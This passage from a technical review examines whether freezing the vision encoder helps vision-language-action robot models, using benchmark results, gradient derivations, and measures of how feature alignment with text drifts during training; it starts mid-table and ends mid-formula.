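| What the team froze | Spoon | Carrot | Stacking | Eggplant | In-distribution average | OOD average |
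|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 | 30 | 0 | 2 | 13.5 | 8.9 |
| DINOv2 and SigLIP | 22 | 24 | 0 | 34 | 20.0 | 15.0 |
| DINOv2 only | 42 | 32 | 6 | 42 | 30.5 | 33.6 |
| SigLIP only | 12 | 10 | 12 | 90 | 31.0 | 29.7 |
| Early language layers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Whole language model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

Freezing both encoders raised both averages by about 6 points, and freezing only one raised them to around 30%. The team concludes that freezing the vision encoder generally helps. But the two best versions each had one trainable encoder, so some adaptation of the visual features evidently helped too.

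The in-distribution percentages are all multiples of two, which suggests 50 trials per task. If so, freezing both encoders raised the total from 27 to 40 successes in 200 trials, a difference that chance could plausibly produce. The gains of about 17 points from freezing one encoder are too large to attribute to chance in the trials, but they could partly reflect luck in training, since the team reports only one result for each version.

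Much of the improvement comes from the eggplant task. The fully fine-tuned model almost never completed it, while the version with only SigLIP frozen succeeded in 90% of trials. On the other three tasks, the average success rate was 26.7% with only DINOv2 frozen, 17.3% with nothing frozen, 15.3% with both encoders frozen and 11.3% with only SigLIP frozen.

The largest out-of-distribution gains were on new objects of familiar kinds, where success rose from 2.0% to 51.3% with only DINOv2 frozen and to 35.3% with only SigLIP frozen. New kinds of object are more relevant to text alignment, because SigLIP's pretraining covered far more kinds of object than any robot dataset. On these, freezing only SigLIP raised success from 12.0% to 22.7%. But freezing DINOv2 as well lowered it to 10.7%, so it's hard to credit the gain to SigLIP's preserved features.

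The team also concludes that preserving DINOv2 matters more than preserving SigLIP, because the published OOD average was higher with DINOv2 frozen (33.6%) than with SigLIP frozen (29.7%). However, the three OOD categories average 31.8% and 29.1%. With perhaps 450 trials per version, a gap of under 3 points is too small to rank the two encoders.

### A weak baseline

A success rate of 13.5% is low for full fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues' fully fine-tuned models reached 47–55% on SimplerEnv, though with larger language models and a different training recipe.

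*MAPS* contains a closer comparison, between MiniVLA-VQ and MiniVLA-OFT. The two have the same encoders and language model, but MiniVLA-VQ outputs codes from a learned vocabulary of short movement sequences. With nothing frozen, MiniVLA-VQ scored 44.0% in-distribution, higher than every frozen version of MiniVLA-OFT, and 32.9% OOD, about the same as their best OOD score.

Besides using a different output format, MiniVLA-VQ was trained with a fifth of MiniVLA-OFT's learning rate and without random changes to the training images. Even so, the comparison suggests that freezing mostly helped MiniVLA-OFT recover from a problem with its training. The team's own method, which keeps the encoders near their original weights without freezing them, produced results consistent with this explanation. MiniVLA-OFT's in-distribution score rose from 13.5% to 30.0%, but MiniVLA-VQ's fell from 44.0% to 42.5%.

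### The LIBERO results

The team trained VLA-Adapter on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated household tasks, and tested it out of distribution on 40 tasks from four other LIBERO suites.

| What the team froze | LIBERO-90 | OOD average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 2.5% |
| DINOv2 and SigLIP | 92% | 2.3% |
| DINOv2 only | 89% | 3.0% |
| SigLIP only | 73% | 1.0% |
| Early language layers | 91% | 4.5% |
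| Whole language model | 29% | 1.5% |
| Whole VLM | 19% | 0.3% |

With ten trials per task, an out-of-distribution (OOD) average of 2.5% is ten successes in 400 trials, and freezing both encoders gave nine successes. These scores are too close to zero to support any conclusion about generalization.

The LIBERO-90 scores are more informative, but they don't follow the same pattern as SimplerEnv. With SigLIP already frozen, also freezing DINOv2 lowered success on SimplerEnv from 31.0% to 20.0% but raised it on LIBERO-90 from 73% to 92%. Freezing vision changed the three versions' LIBERO scores by +9, +6 and −10 points, although *MAPS* describes the gains as small but consistent, at around 5%.

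Freezing the early language layers while training both encoders gave 91%, almost the same as freezing both encoders. On this benchmark, the benefit may therefore have come from changing fewer weights, regardless of which ones, rather than from preserving the pretrained visual features. On SimplerEnv, however, freezing those same language layers reduced success to zero. The 83% baseline is again low, because MiniVLA-OFT reached 91% on LIBERO-90 with nothing frozen.

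In another test on LIBERO-90, the team froze one of MiniVLA-VQ's two encoders, and success fell from 79% to 75%.

The team also illustrates the effect with one task, putting a bowl on a plate. The fully fine-tuned robot reached for a cabinet instead. With the vision encoders frozen, the robot grasped the bowl but failed to place it accurately on the plate. One would expect this result if frozen features identify the right object but support less precise movement, although it is only one example.

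### Policies designed around frozen components

Some developers freeze the encoder by design, mainly to reduce the computation needed for training. Wang and colleagues built VLA-Adapter to allow this. Its policy network has 97 million parameters and 24 layers, one for each layer of the language model. Each policy layer receives features of the image and instruction tokens, and of 64 learned query tokens, from the matching language-model layer. A learned gate, initially closed, controls how much of the image and instruction features gets through. The policy can therefore use information from every language-model layer, whereas many other designs use only the last.

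In one experiment, the whole VLM was frozen, including both encoders, and only the query tokens and the policy network were trained. On LIBERO-Long, a suite of ten longer tasks, this version succeeded in 86.4% of trials, compared with 95.0% when the VLM was fine-tuned with LoRA, even though the policy was designed to get the most out of a frozen VLM. Since the language model was frozen too, the experiment doesn't show how much of the 8.6-point loss came from freezing the encoders.

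For comparison, Wang and colleagues list two other systems with frozen VLMs on the same suite. SmolVLA, a small VLA designed to use a frozen VLM, scored 77.0%. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements, scored 0.0%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its extra action tokens, which start as zeros and can't be trained while the VLM is frozen, so the score isn't evidence that its visual features are poor.

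The 86.4% is also far above the 19% that *MAPS* reports for the same design, again with the whole VLM frozen, when trained on LIBERO-90. A small policy network may be able to learn ten tasks from fixed features but not ninety. The two teams' training settings also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

In *Towards VLA-Dreamer*, Mastouri Kashani, Habekost and Wermter (2026) suspect, like OpenVLA's developers, that a frozen vision encoder such as SmolVLA's may miss the exact location of objects. For their own project they prefer OpenVLA or π0-FAST, a VLA built on PaliGemma, because robot training updated both models' encoders. Their paper is a proposal without results, so it offers no evidence that the updated encoders are better.

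One team plans to freeze the vision encoder while adapting a VLA to its own robot, because it also wants to train a second network to predict how the encoder's features will change after each action. If the encoder kept changing during adaptation, those predictions would no longer match its features.

The table below summarizes how the vision encoder is handled in several VLAs. The entries for SmolVLA and π0-FAST are second-hand, and the others come from the people who trained the models.

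| Model | Vision encoder during robot training | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Trained with the rest of the model | *OpenVLA* |
| π0-FAST | Trained | Mastouri Kashani and colleagues |
| SmolVLA | Frozen | Mastouri Kashani and colleagues |
| VLA-Adapter | LoRA fine-tuning of the VLM, with a fully frozen VLM as an alternative | Wang and colleagues |
| MiniVLA-OFT | Trained in the baseline, frozen in some tests | *MAPS* |
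| Compact DINOv2 policy | Trained | Chen and colleagues |

### Choosing an encoder to freeze

The choice of encoder matters more if the encoder will stay frozen, because robot training can't correct its weaknesses. In *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale*, Zeng and She (2026) tested whether the best encoder for a small VLA is also the best for a larger one, using SmolVLA (450 million parameters) and π0.5 (3.3 billion).

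In one experiment, researchers replaced the vision encoder in each VLA with one of four others, including SigLIP and a small DINOv2. They froze the new encoder and the rest of the model, and trained only a small connecting layer for 2,000 steps on LIBERO recordings. They then tested each pairing of model and encoder on recordings held back from training, and scored it by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted and recorded commands.

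| Model and task suite | SigLIP error | DINOv2 error |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 0.0706 | 0.0734 |
| SmolVLA, LIBERO-Object | 0.0628 | 0.0675 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Spatial | 0.0267 | 0.0256 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Object | 0.0215 | 0.0217 |

SigLIP had the lowest error of the four encoders on SmolVLA. On π0.5, DINOv2 was 4% ahead of SigLIP on LIBERO-Spatial and practically tied with it on the other suite, so the change in ranking depends on the LIBERO-Spatial result. In one of the three training runs behind that result, the two encoders differed by only 0.00001.

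A control experiment weakens this result further. Zeng and She randomly rearranged the pixels of every image, which preserves its colours but destroys its layout. On π0.5 with LIBERO-Spatial, SigLIP's error rose by only 3.9%. The model was hardly using the layout of the scene, so DINOv2's lead there is weak evidence that it locates objects better than SigLIP.

How the encoders were connected to the rest of the model also had a large effect. Passing each model's original encoder through the new connecting layer raised the error by 45–56% on SmolVLA and lowered it by 50–52% on π0.5. These changes are far larger than the differences between SigLIP and DINOv2. A frozen encoder's features can evidently be more or less useful depending on how they are connected to the rest of the model.

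These errors measure how well the models predicted commands for recorded situations, not how often they completed tasks. On a robot, a small mistake can lead to a situation absent from the recordings, but that couldn't happen in this test. Zeng and She couldn't measure success because the released models didn't fit LIBERO's simulated arm and almost never completed a task.

Training the encoders slightly, using LoRA at rank 8, lowered the error in all four combinations tested, by between 9% and 22%, so even here a fully frozen encoder was not the best option. The test covered one suite and one training run per combination.

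### Why the studies disagree

The studies that found large losses from freezing differ from *MAPS* in several ways, and controlled experiments have tested only some of these differences.

Prior training on robot actions can't explain why freezing the encoder helps in some cases and hurts in others, though it is the best-tested difference between them. Zhang and colleagues showed that such training recovers much of the loss from freezing. But freezing helped in *MAPS* even though the encoders had no robot training, and it hurt on the Franka arm even though OpenVLA's encoder had plenty.

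Other trainable parts may partly make up for a frozen encoder. In one test, Zeng and She kept the encoder frozen and replaced the simple connecting layer with a network of about 60 million parameters. On SmolVLA, the error fell by 17% with SigLIP and 14% with DINOv2. This supports the idea that frozen features hold useful information in a form that is hard to use, at least for predicting recorded commands.

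The size of the rest of the model doesn't explain the conflicting results. Freezing the vision encoder hurt both Chen and colleagues' tiny policy and Zhang and colleagues' models with billions of parameters, but it helped models of intermediate size in *MAPS*. Models with small language models don't always benefit either, since freezing one encoder made MiniVLA-VQ worse.

The part of the model that produces actions clearly matters when the whole VLM is frozen, since VLA-Adapter reached 86.4% and OpenVLA-OFT reached zero. These studies don't test whether it also determines if freezing the encoder helps or hurts. Zhang and colleagues' models and MiniVLA-OFT produce movements in much the same way, yet freezing the encoder had opposite effects on them.

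Whether freezing helps may also depend on the amount and variety of robot data, but this is a conjecture. With few demonstrations, a trainable encoder might learn accidental features of the recordings, which freezing would prevent. *MAPS* similarly explains the poor results of full fine-tuning on its real robot with 600 demonstrations. But freezing also hurt performance on OpenVLA's Franka arm, with only 200 demonstrations. A proper test would train frozen and unfrozen versions of one VLA on increasing amounts of the same data, and separately vary the number of tasks.

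Test conditions can't be the whole explanation either. Freezing helped MiniVLA-OFT most on out-of-distribution tests, but it greatly reduced success in Calvin's recoloured scene. The largest gains in *MAPS* came with new objects. Freezing may specifically protect the recognition of unfamiliar objects, but no one in these studies ran the same pair of models on both kinds of test.

The most plausible explanation is that full fine-tuning went badly in the cases where freezing helped.

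The fully fine-tuned MiniVLA-OFT did far worse than MiniVLA-VQ on SimplerEnv, and the fully fine-tuned VLA-Adapter did worse than MiniVLA-OFT on LIBERO-90. The weaker model's learning rate was five times as high as the other's on SimplerEnv and twice as high on LIBERO-90. MiniVLA-VQ, which did worse with a frozen encoder, had the lowest learning rate of the three on LIBERO-90.

A high learning rate could damage the encoder early in training, and freezing would prevent this. PaliGemma's developers guarded against the same risk. The models differ in other ways too, so this explanation is also a conjecture. Testing it would require tuning the learning rate separately for the frozen and trainable versions of each model. *MAPS* lists one rate for each model and benchmark, which it calls optimal, but doesn't list separate rates for each choice of frozen parts.

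## How action training moves visual features away from text

When a VLA's vision encoder is trainable, every update to it comes from an error in a predicted movement. If OpenVLA gives the correct action token a probability of 0.6, the gradient pushes that token's score up with a strength of 0.4 and the other scores down with a combined strength of 0.4. Backpropagation, which works out how each weight contributed to the error, carries this signal back through Llama 2 to the 256 visual tokens, then through the projector to the encoder.

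Let $z_i$ be the encoder's feature vector for patch $i$, and $u_i$ the vector that the projector makes from it. By the chain rule, the gradient for the encoder's weights $\omega$ is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{action}}}{\partial \omega}=\sum_{i=1}^{256}\left(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial\omega}\right)^{\top}\left(\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial z_i}\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial L_{\text{action}}}{\partial u_i}$$

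The last factor comes from the language model and measures how a small change in visual token $i$ affects the loss. The middle factor converts this into a direction for the encoder's features, and the first converts that direction into changes to the encoder's weights.

The gradient in action training contains no text vectors, unlike the gradient in contrastive pretraining. If an update moves the features of a carrot away from the vector for "a photo of a carrot", the action loss doesn't rise, so nothing in later training corrects the move.

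Language still affects the encoder indirectly, because Llama 2 takes the instruction as input and $\partial L_{\text{action}}/\partial u_i$ therefore depends on the instruction's words. If the right movement depends on whether the instruction names the carrot or the sponge, the gradient favours visual features that help the language model distinguish the two. This supports language-model alignment only as far as the words change the action, and it does not help preserve the match with SigLIP's original text encoder.

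### A change that leaves every action the same

The earlier example of a rotation that the projector reverses extends to any invertible change of the features. The projector's first layer multiplies each feature vector $z$ by a matrix $W$ and adds a constant vector. Suppose training replaces every $z$ with $Rz$, where $R$ is any invertible matrix, and replaces $W$ with $WR^{-1}$. Then

$$(WR^{-1})(Rz)=Wz$$

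The language model's input stays the same, and so does every action. But the cosine between the features and a fixed text vector $y$ has changed:

$$\frac{z\cdot y}{\|z\|\,\|y\|}\quad\longrightarrow\quad\frac{(Rz)\cdot y}{\|Rz\|\,\|y\|}$$

A suitable $R$ can turn a given feature vector to point in any direction, so the new cosine can take any value from −1 to 1. Suppose the feature vector is $(1,0)$ for carrots and $(0,1)$ for sponges, and each word's text vector equals the feature vector of its object. If $R$ swaps the two coordinates, zero-shot classification labels every carrot a sponge and every sponge a carrot, but the robot still picks up the right object.

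This simplifies OpenVLA slightly, since a zero-shot test would first pass the changed tokens through SigLIP's last block and pooling head, which fine-tuning did not update. The output would very likely still fail to match the text, though less predictably.

*OpenVLA*'s projector has two layers, but even one linear layer can largely fit visual features to a language model. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes training only a linear layer between a frozen vision transformer and a frozen language model. That layer has to do all the fitting, and it could compensate for a change of $R$ in the encoder equally well.

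The argument shows that robot training permits drift, meaning a change in the features the encoder gives for the same image, but not that gradient descent causes it. The loss is constant along these compensated changes, so its exact gradient has no component in their direction. Most drift in practice is therefore probably a by-product of updates that improve the predicted actions, with some contribution from noise and from the way optimizers rescale gradients.

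### One training step by hand

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) shows how such a by-product arises in very small models of the form $f(x)=v\cdot Bx$. The matrix $B$ represents the pretrained encoder and turns an input $x$ into features. The vector $v$, called the head, turns the features into a single output.

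Take one training example $x$ with target $y$, and let the loss be half the squared error. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on $B$ changes the features of any input $x'$, including inputs outside the training data, by

$$\Delta(Bx')=\eta\,\big(y-f(x)\big)\,(x\cdot x')\,v$$

The features move along $v$, the direction the output depends on. The distance grows with the error and with the overlap $x\cdot x'$ between the two inputs.

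Let $B$ start as the identity matrix, so the features initially equal the inputs, and let $v=(1,1)$. The training input is $(1,0)$ with a target of 3, and the step size is 0.25. The model predicts 1, so the error is 2 and the feature vector moves by $0.25\times2\times1\times(1,1)=(0.5,0.5)$, from $(1,0)$ to $(1.5,0.5)$.

Suppose a text encoder that is not part of this training assigns $(1,0)$ to this input's caption and $(0,1)$ to another caption. The cosine between the input's features and its own caption falls from 1 to 0.949, and the cosine with the other caption rises from 0 to 0.316. An unseen input $(0,1)$ keeps its features because its dot product with the training input is zero. With $v$ fixed, further steps would bring the trained input's features to $(2,1)$, where the prediction is correct and the cosines are 0.894 and 0.447.

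The right caption still wins in this example, but real CLIP models decide between classes on much smaller differences in cosine.

### Distorted features and unfamiliar inputs

Training changes the features in some directions but not others, which Kumar and colleagues call *feature distortion*. Its effect on accuracy is easiest to see with a single feature. Suppose the correct answer is $3x_1+3x_2$, the pretrained feature is $x_1+x_2$, and the head is a single number that starts at 1. The only training input is again $(1,0)$.

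- If only the head learns, it rises to 3, and the model is then right on every input.
- If the head and the feature learn together by very small steps, the head and the feature's weight on $x_1$ both rise to $\sqrt{3}\approx1.73$. Their product is 3, so the training input comes out right. The weight on $x_2$ is still 1, so for the unseen input $(0,1)$ the model predicts 1.73 instead of 3.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models with good pretrained features and a head that starts from random or zero weights. The error on data with components outside the span of the training inputs stays above a fixed positive amount throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early doesn't remove it.

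They also compared full fine-tuning with training only the head in real image classifiers, mostly ResNet-50 networks. On average, full fine-tuning was more accurate in-distribution (85.1% against 82.9%) but less accurate out-of-distribution (59.3% against 66.2%). This pattern depended on the quality of the pretrained features. When they switched to older pretrained weights with weaker features on a set of animal photographs, full fine-tuning was also more accurate out-of-distribution (71% against 66%).

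That exception may be the more relevant case for robots. If pretrained features don't suit control, as the losses from freezing suggest, the theory doesn't predict that freezing will help in unfamiliar scenes. Zhang and colleagues found that freezing caused large losses in Calvin's recoloured scene.

The theory also does not address contrastive alignment. Its distance between two feature extractors ignores rotations, since $(Uv)\cdot(UBx)=v\cdot Bx$ for any rotation $U$. A rotated copy of a perfect encoder is therefore at distance zero from the original, even though its features would no longer align with the text encoder's.

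### Why unseen images move too

In the worked step, the unseen input kept its features only because the two inputs had no overlap and the encoder had no other shared weights. If the encoder also adds a constant vector $c$ to the features, as nearly every neural network layer does, the same training step moves $c$ from $(0,0)$ to $(0.5,0.5)$. This changes the unseen input's features from $(0,1)$ to $(0.5,1.5)$ and lowers their cosine with its caption to 0.949.

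A vision transformer applies the same weights to every patch of every image, so an edge or an orange area in a kitchen passes through many of the same computations as one in a street. An update that changes how the network processes images of a robot's kitchen will usually change how it processes images of a street as well. The size of that change depends on how much the computations for the two images overlap, and they rarely have no overlap.

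Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on some varieties of animal and measured how far the features of each image moved. The average was 0.0188 for images like the training data and 0.0167 for other varieties of the same animals. The features of the unfamiliar images moved less, as the theory predicts, but they still moved 89% as far.

Training the head first and then the whole network reduced the movement to 0.0011 and 0.0009. Most of it had apparently come from fitting features to a head with random initial weights. VLAs have a similar starting point, because their outputs don't yet stand for robot movements. OpenVLA, for instance, reuses rare text tokens as action tokens, so its first gradients would probably be poor guides for the encoder. However, *OpenVLA* reports no benefit from raising the learning rate gradually, the precaution that PaliGemma's developers took. Either the early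 damage was small, or it didn't affect the robot's performance after long training. Contrastive alignment could have suffered in either case.

### Weakened image-text links in CLIP

The closest measured counterpart comes from image classification. Nam, Heo and Lee (2024), in *Lipsum-FT*, fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder and then compared it with the original text encoder. They define the *energy* of an image $x$ and a text $t$ as minus the dot product of their vectors, so a good match has low energy. Their measure of change is the average squared difference in energy before and after fine-tuning:

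$$\text{EnergyGap}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big(F_{\text{after}}(x)\cdot G(t)-F_{\text{before}}(x)\cdot G(t)\big)^2$$

Here $F$ is the image encoder and $G$ is the unchanged text encoder. The texts are 10,000 random strings of eight tokens, so the measure covers much more than the class names used in training. Rotating the image vectors but not the text vectors would increase the measure, and the action loss does not penalize this kind of change. The measure also counts harmless changes. For example, it would increase if every text's score for an image rose by the same amount, even though the image would get the same label.

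Ordinary fine-tuning increased the gap. Across a range of fine-tuning methods, models with a smaller gap kept more of their accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images. The table gives one CLIP model's accuracy before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

| Test images | Original CLIP | Fine-tuned CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.2% | 82.8% |
| ImageNetV2, new photographs collected in a similar way | 62.0% | 72.6% |
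| ImageNet-R, paintings, toys and other renditions | 76.3% | 68.5% |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen because they fool classifiers | 52.1% | 39.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.7% | 48.0% |

These scores don't isolate the image-text match, because the classifier's weights started as text vectors but changed during training. An experiment on bird photographs isolates it better. Nam and colleagues kept the classifier's weights fixed at the text vectors and fine-tuned the image encoder on 150 of 200 species. Accuracy on those 150 rose from 55.3% to 83.1%, while accuracy on the other 50 fell from 52.5% to 33.6%.

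Some of that fall may only reflect a bias towards the trained species, since the model could choose among all 200. Even so, the result is a bad sign for VLAs, because this training weakened the match for closely related classes even with 150 text vectors in its loss, and robot training keeps none. On the other hand, learning to move an arm might disturb the distinctions between species less than classification does, since classification trains an encoder to separate them.

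CLIP's behavior also didn't match the feature-distortion theory. Nam and colleagues found that its features for unfamiliar kinds of images moved about as far as those for familiar ones, and farther on one dataset. They suggest that the theory's assumptions of a linear network and of unfamiliar data orthogonal to the training data don't hold in practice.

The distance that image features move is a poor guide to how much alignment with text they lose. In one comparison, training with a penalty on any movement of the features gave 72.0% accuracy on ImageNet-R. Penalizing only changes in the features' scores against random texts gave 75.9%, nearly the original 76.3%. So features can move a fair amount and still match text, provided they move in directions that don't change their text scores. The action loss has no term that favours those directions.

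### Encoders trained inside VLMs

More recent studies have examined encoders trained through a language model, which is closer to what happens in a VLA. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) trained VLMs containing SigLIP 2 on either example answers or pairs of better and worse answers, then detached the encoder and tested it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on its features. It concluded that this training changes the visual features as well as the language model.

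A linear probe can't reveal a loss of contrastive alignment, though. If the features change from $z$ to $Rz$, a new probe can learn weights that undo $R$, just as the projector can, and reach the same accuracy. Zero-shot classification can't adjust this way because it uses the old text vectors as its weights. An encoder's probe score could therefore hold steady or even improve while its features lose their alignment with text.

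*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) suggests that training inside a VLM can replace much of what contrastive pretraining contributed. The experiment used MetaCLIP encoders, which are similar to CLIP, pretrained for 2, 4, 8 or 13 passes through their image-text data. Longer pretraining initially gave better linear-probe scores. But after identical multimodal training, it did not improve answers to questions about images, and the encoder with the shortest pretraining scored highest. An encoder that started from random weights did about as well. Cutting the encoder's learning rate to a tenth made little difference.

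Robot training probably doesn't go that far. Chen and colleagues' small policy performed much better with a pretrained DINOv2 than with one started from random weights, even though both were fully trained on robot data. But training can preserve useful pretrained features while changing their coordinates, and neither experiment compares an encoder with its original text encoder.

The result was different when the text encoder stayed in the loss. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) describes refining CLIP's image encoder against a frozen text encoder, then putting it into LLaVA-1.5 without retraining the projector or the language model. LLaVA still worked but didn't improve. With fixed text vectors, rotating the image vectors alone would normally raise the loss, so the features can drift much less. This fits the compensation argument, but LLaVA uses patch tokens, which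 the text encoder constrains only indirectly. The refinement may simply have been too slight to disturb them.

Alignment inside the language model depends less on the encoder's exact coordinates. According to *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026), training a VLM to follow instructions about images aligns visual features with existing text representations in the language model's middle layers. Fine-tuning only those layers preserved performance on vision-centred benchmarks. If a VLA's language model remains trainable, it can presumably keep making this kind of adjustment as the encoder drifts.

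### Conditions in robot training that could increase the drift

Robot training differs from these experiments in its images, instructions and length. The studies above didn't vary these factors in a VLA, so their effects on drift are mostly inferred.

Robot recordings show a narrow range of scenes. One lab's dataset may contain thousands of images of the same arm over the same few tables. Updates from similar images tend to point the same way and add up, whereas updates from varied images would partly cancel. The recordings also lack images of streets or animals that could expose damage to other features. To broaden the data, OpenVLA's developers favoured more varied datasets, but they also restricted the collection to single-arm manipulation. They added DROID, a particularly diverse dataset, at a weight of 10%, but removed it for the last third of training because the model was still predicting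 DROID's actions poorly.

Narrow data could also reduce drift, because a model that quickly learns to predict the actions makes smaller errors and so receives smaller gradients. In the linear theory, training on fewer kinds of input also leaves more directions unchanged.

Repeated instructions weaken the only way language can influence the encoder. If every recording at a certain sink is labelled "put the carrot on the plate", the model can predict the movement from the sink alone. The gradient then does little to keep the encoder's features for carrots distinct from those for other orange objects. Recordings that pair the same scene with different instructions would help keep them distinct, but again would align the features only with the VLA's own language model.

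Action training differs most clearly from VLM training in its length. OpenVLA went through its data 27 times, while VLMs usually take one or two passes. Its performance on robots kept improving until it predicted more than 95% of the training action tokens correctly. By then the model may be fitting quirks of individual recordings, since neighbouring action bins can differ by a fraction of a millimetre and human operators aren't that consistent. Some of this fitting could take place in the vision encoder.

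Nam and colleagues found that more training steps and higher learning rates both improved CLIP's accuracy on familiar images but reduced it on unfamiliar ones. They tried learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.00003. OpenVLA's constant rate of 0.00002 is towards the top of that range, although the same rate can have different effects in different models.

CLIP's outputs can also keep changing after training stops improving accuracy on the trained classes. In *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the average absolute difference between the original CLIP's class scores and those of a model learning to recognize types of car. Accuracy on the trained classes levelled off, but the difference kept growing, and accuracy on unseen classes eventually declined. The model was trained by learning extra prompt vectors for CLIP's two encoders instead of retraining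 all the weights, so the result only suggests what might happen with a fully trainable encoder.

OpenVLA's case also differs because its extra passes over the training data improved the robot's performance. Stopping after two passes would have lost some of that improvement, and its developers had no reason to check whether the visual features still matched a text encoder that their model didn't contain. To separate the effects of scene variety, instruction variety and training length, one could train copies of a VLA for the same number of steps on few or many scenes, with fixed or varied instructions, and run a zero-shot test on the encoder at regular intervals.

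## Measuring how far the encoder has moved

A zero-shot test is one of several ways to compare an encoder before and after robot training. Different tests can give opposite results for the same pair of encoders, because each test holds different things fixed. Four are relevant here:

- *Zero-shot accuracy* with the original text encoder tests contrastive alignment directly, because the text vectors stay the same while the image features change.
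- *Old-probe accuracy* uses a concept probe, a simple classifier that recognizes a human-named concept such as "cup" from a model's features. One trains the probe on the original features and applies it unchanged to the new ones. Its accuracy falls if the concept now lies in a different direction.
- *Retrained-probe accuracy* comes from a new classifier trained on the new features. It falls only if a simple classifier can no longer find the concept in them.
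- *Linear CKA* (centred kernel alignment) is a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two encoders arrange the same images relative to one another. It needs neither labels nor text.

To compute linear CKA, run the same $N$ images through both encoders. Put the old features of image $i$ in row $i$ of a matrix $X$ and the new features in row $i$ of a matrix $Y$. Then centre both matrices by subtracting each column's average from that column, which gives $X_c$ and $Y_c$. Now let $K=X_cX_c^{\top}$ and $L=Y_cY_c^{\top}$. Each is an $N$ by $N$ table of dot products between images, one according to the old encoder and the other according to the new. CKA is the cosine similarity of these two tables:

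$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

Centring matters because the features of all images often share a large component. Suppose two encoders each give one number per image. For four images, the first gives 11, 11, 9, 9 and the second gives 11, 9, 11, 9. The encoders group the images in unrelated ways, and the centred score is 0. Without centring, the formula gives 0.98, almost entirely because all the numbers are near 10.

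### One drift scored four ways

Suppose the text vector for "cup" is $(1,0)$ and the one for "bottle" is $(0,1)$. Before robot training, the encoder gives an image of a cup the features $(0.9,0.1)$ and an image of a bottle $(0.1,0.9)$. Robot training then swaps the two axes, so the cup image's features become $(0.1,0.9)$ and the bottle image's become $(0.9,0.1)$.

Zero-shot classification picks the text vector with the larger dot product with the image vector. The cup's scores for "cup" and "bottle" were 0.9 and 0.1 before the swap and are 0.1 and 0.9 after it. The bottle's scores also swap, so both are misclassified and accuracy falls from 100% to 0%.

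An old probe might subtract the second number from the first and output "cup" when the result is positive. Before fine-tuning, the result was 0.8 for the cup and −0.8 for the bottle. Afterward, it is −0.8 for the cup and 0.8 for the bottle, so the old probe's accuracy also falls to 0. A retrained probe learns to subtract the first number from the second and is right every time.

For CKA, the average feature vector is $(0.5,0.5)$ both before and after. Centring gives

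$$X_c=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&-0.4\\-0.4&0.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y_c=\begin{pmatrix}-0.4&0.4\\0.4&-0.4\end{pmatrix}=-X_c$$

The minus signs cancel in $Y_cY_c^{\top}$, so $L=K$ and CKA is 1.

Centred linear CKA always equals 1 for two images if both encoders tell them apart, so the two-image example is weak evidence by itself. But rotating or reflecting every feature vector by the same matrix $R$ gives a score of 1 for any number of images. In that case $Y_c=X_cR$ and $L=X_cRR^{\top}X_c^{\top}$, and since $RR^{\top}$ is the identity matrix, $L=K$. High CKA therefore doesn't show that the encoder is still aligned with text.

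Low CKA doesn't show that image-text alignment was lost, either. Suppose there are four images: a cup on the left of a table, a cup on the right, a bottle on the left and a bottle on the right. The encoder keeps its old features but adds a third number, 1 for left and −1 for right. The text vectors have a zero for this third number, so the zero-shot labels stay the same. But CKA falls to 0.30 because the images now differ mainly by the object's position.

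The table gives the results for these four images. It also includes a drift that adds $(0,1)$ to the features of every image.

| Change to the features | Zero-shot | Old probe | Retrained probe | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Swap the two axes | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Add $(0,1)$ to every image | 50% | 50% | 100% | 1 |
| Add a third number for position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.30 |

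Adding the same vector everywhere makes both tests with fixed weights label every image a bottle, but CKA does not change because centring removes the shift. If *OpenVLA*'s explanation is right and the original encoder records positions too coarsely, robot training should produce a change more like the position example. A large drop in CKA could then reflect useful learning that leaves the match with text intact.

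### Drift inside the language model

*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses linear CKA to compare three checkpoints, or saved stages of training, for both OpenVLA and π0.5. The first is the VLM that the VLA started from (Prismatic for OpenVLA, PaliGemma for π0.5), the second is the VLA after its large-scale robot training, and the third is that VLA after further fine-tuning on LIBERO.

They ran image-text pairs through each checkpoint. Some came from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, and the others were LIBERO images with their task instructions. They reworded the captions and instructions as image descriptions, beginning "A photo of" for COCO and "A photo of a robot" for LIBERO, to avoid confusing a change in the features with a change in the type of request.

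At each layer of the language model, they averaged the model's internal vectors in three ways: over the image tokens, over the text tokens, and over both together. From these averages they computed two kinds of score:

- *Cross-modal CKA* compares the image averages with the text averages at one layer of one checkpoint. It is high when pairs with similar images also have similar text.
- *Drift CKA* compares the same kind of average at the same layer of two checkpoints, then takes the mean over all layers. Despite the name, a high score means little drift.

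If $V_a^{\ell}$ and $V_b^{\ell}$ hold the image averages at layer $\ell$ of checkpoints $a$ and $b$, the visual drift score over a set of layers $\mathcal{L}$ is

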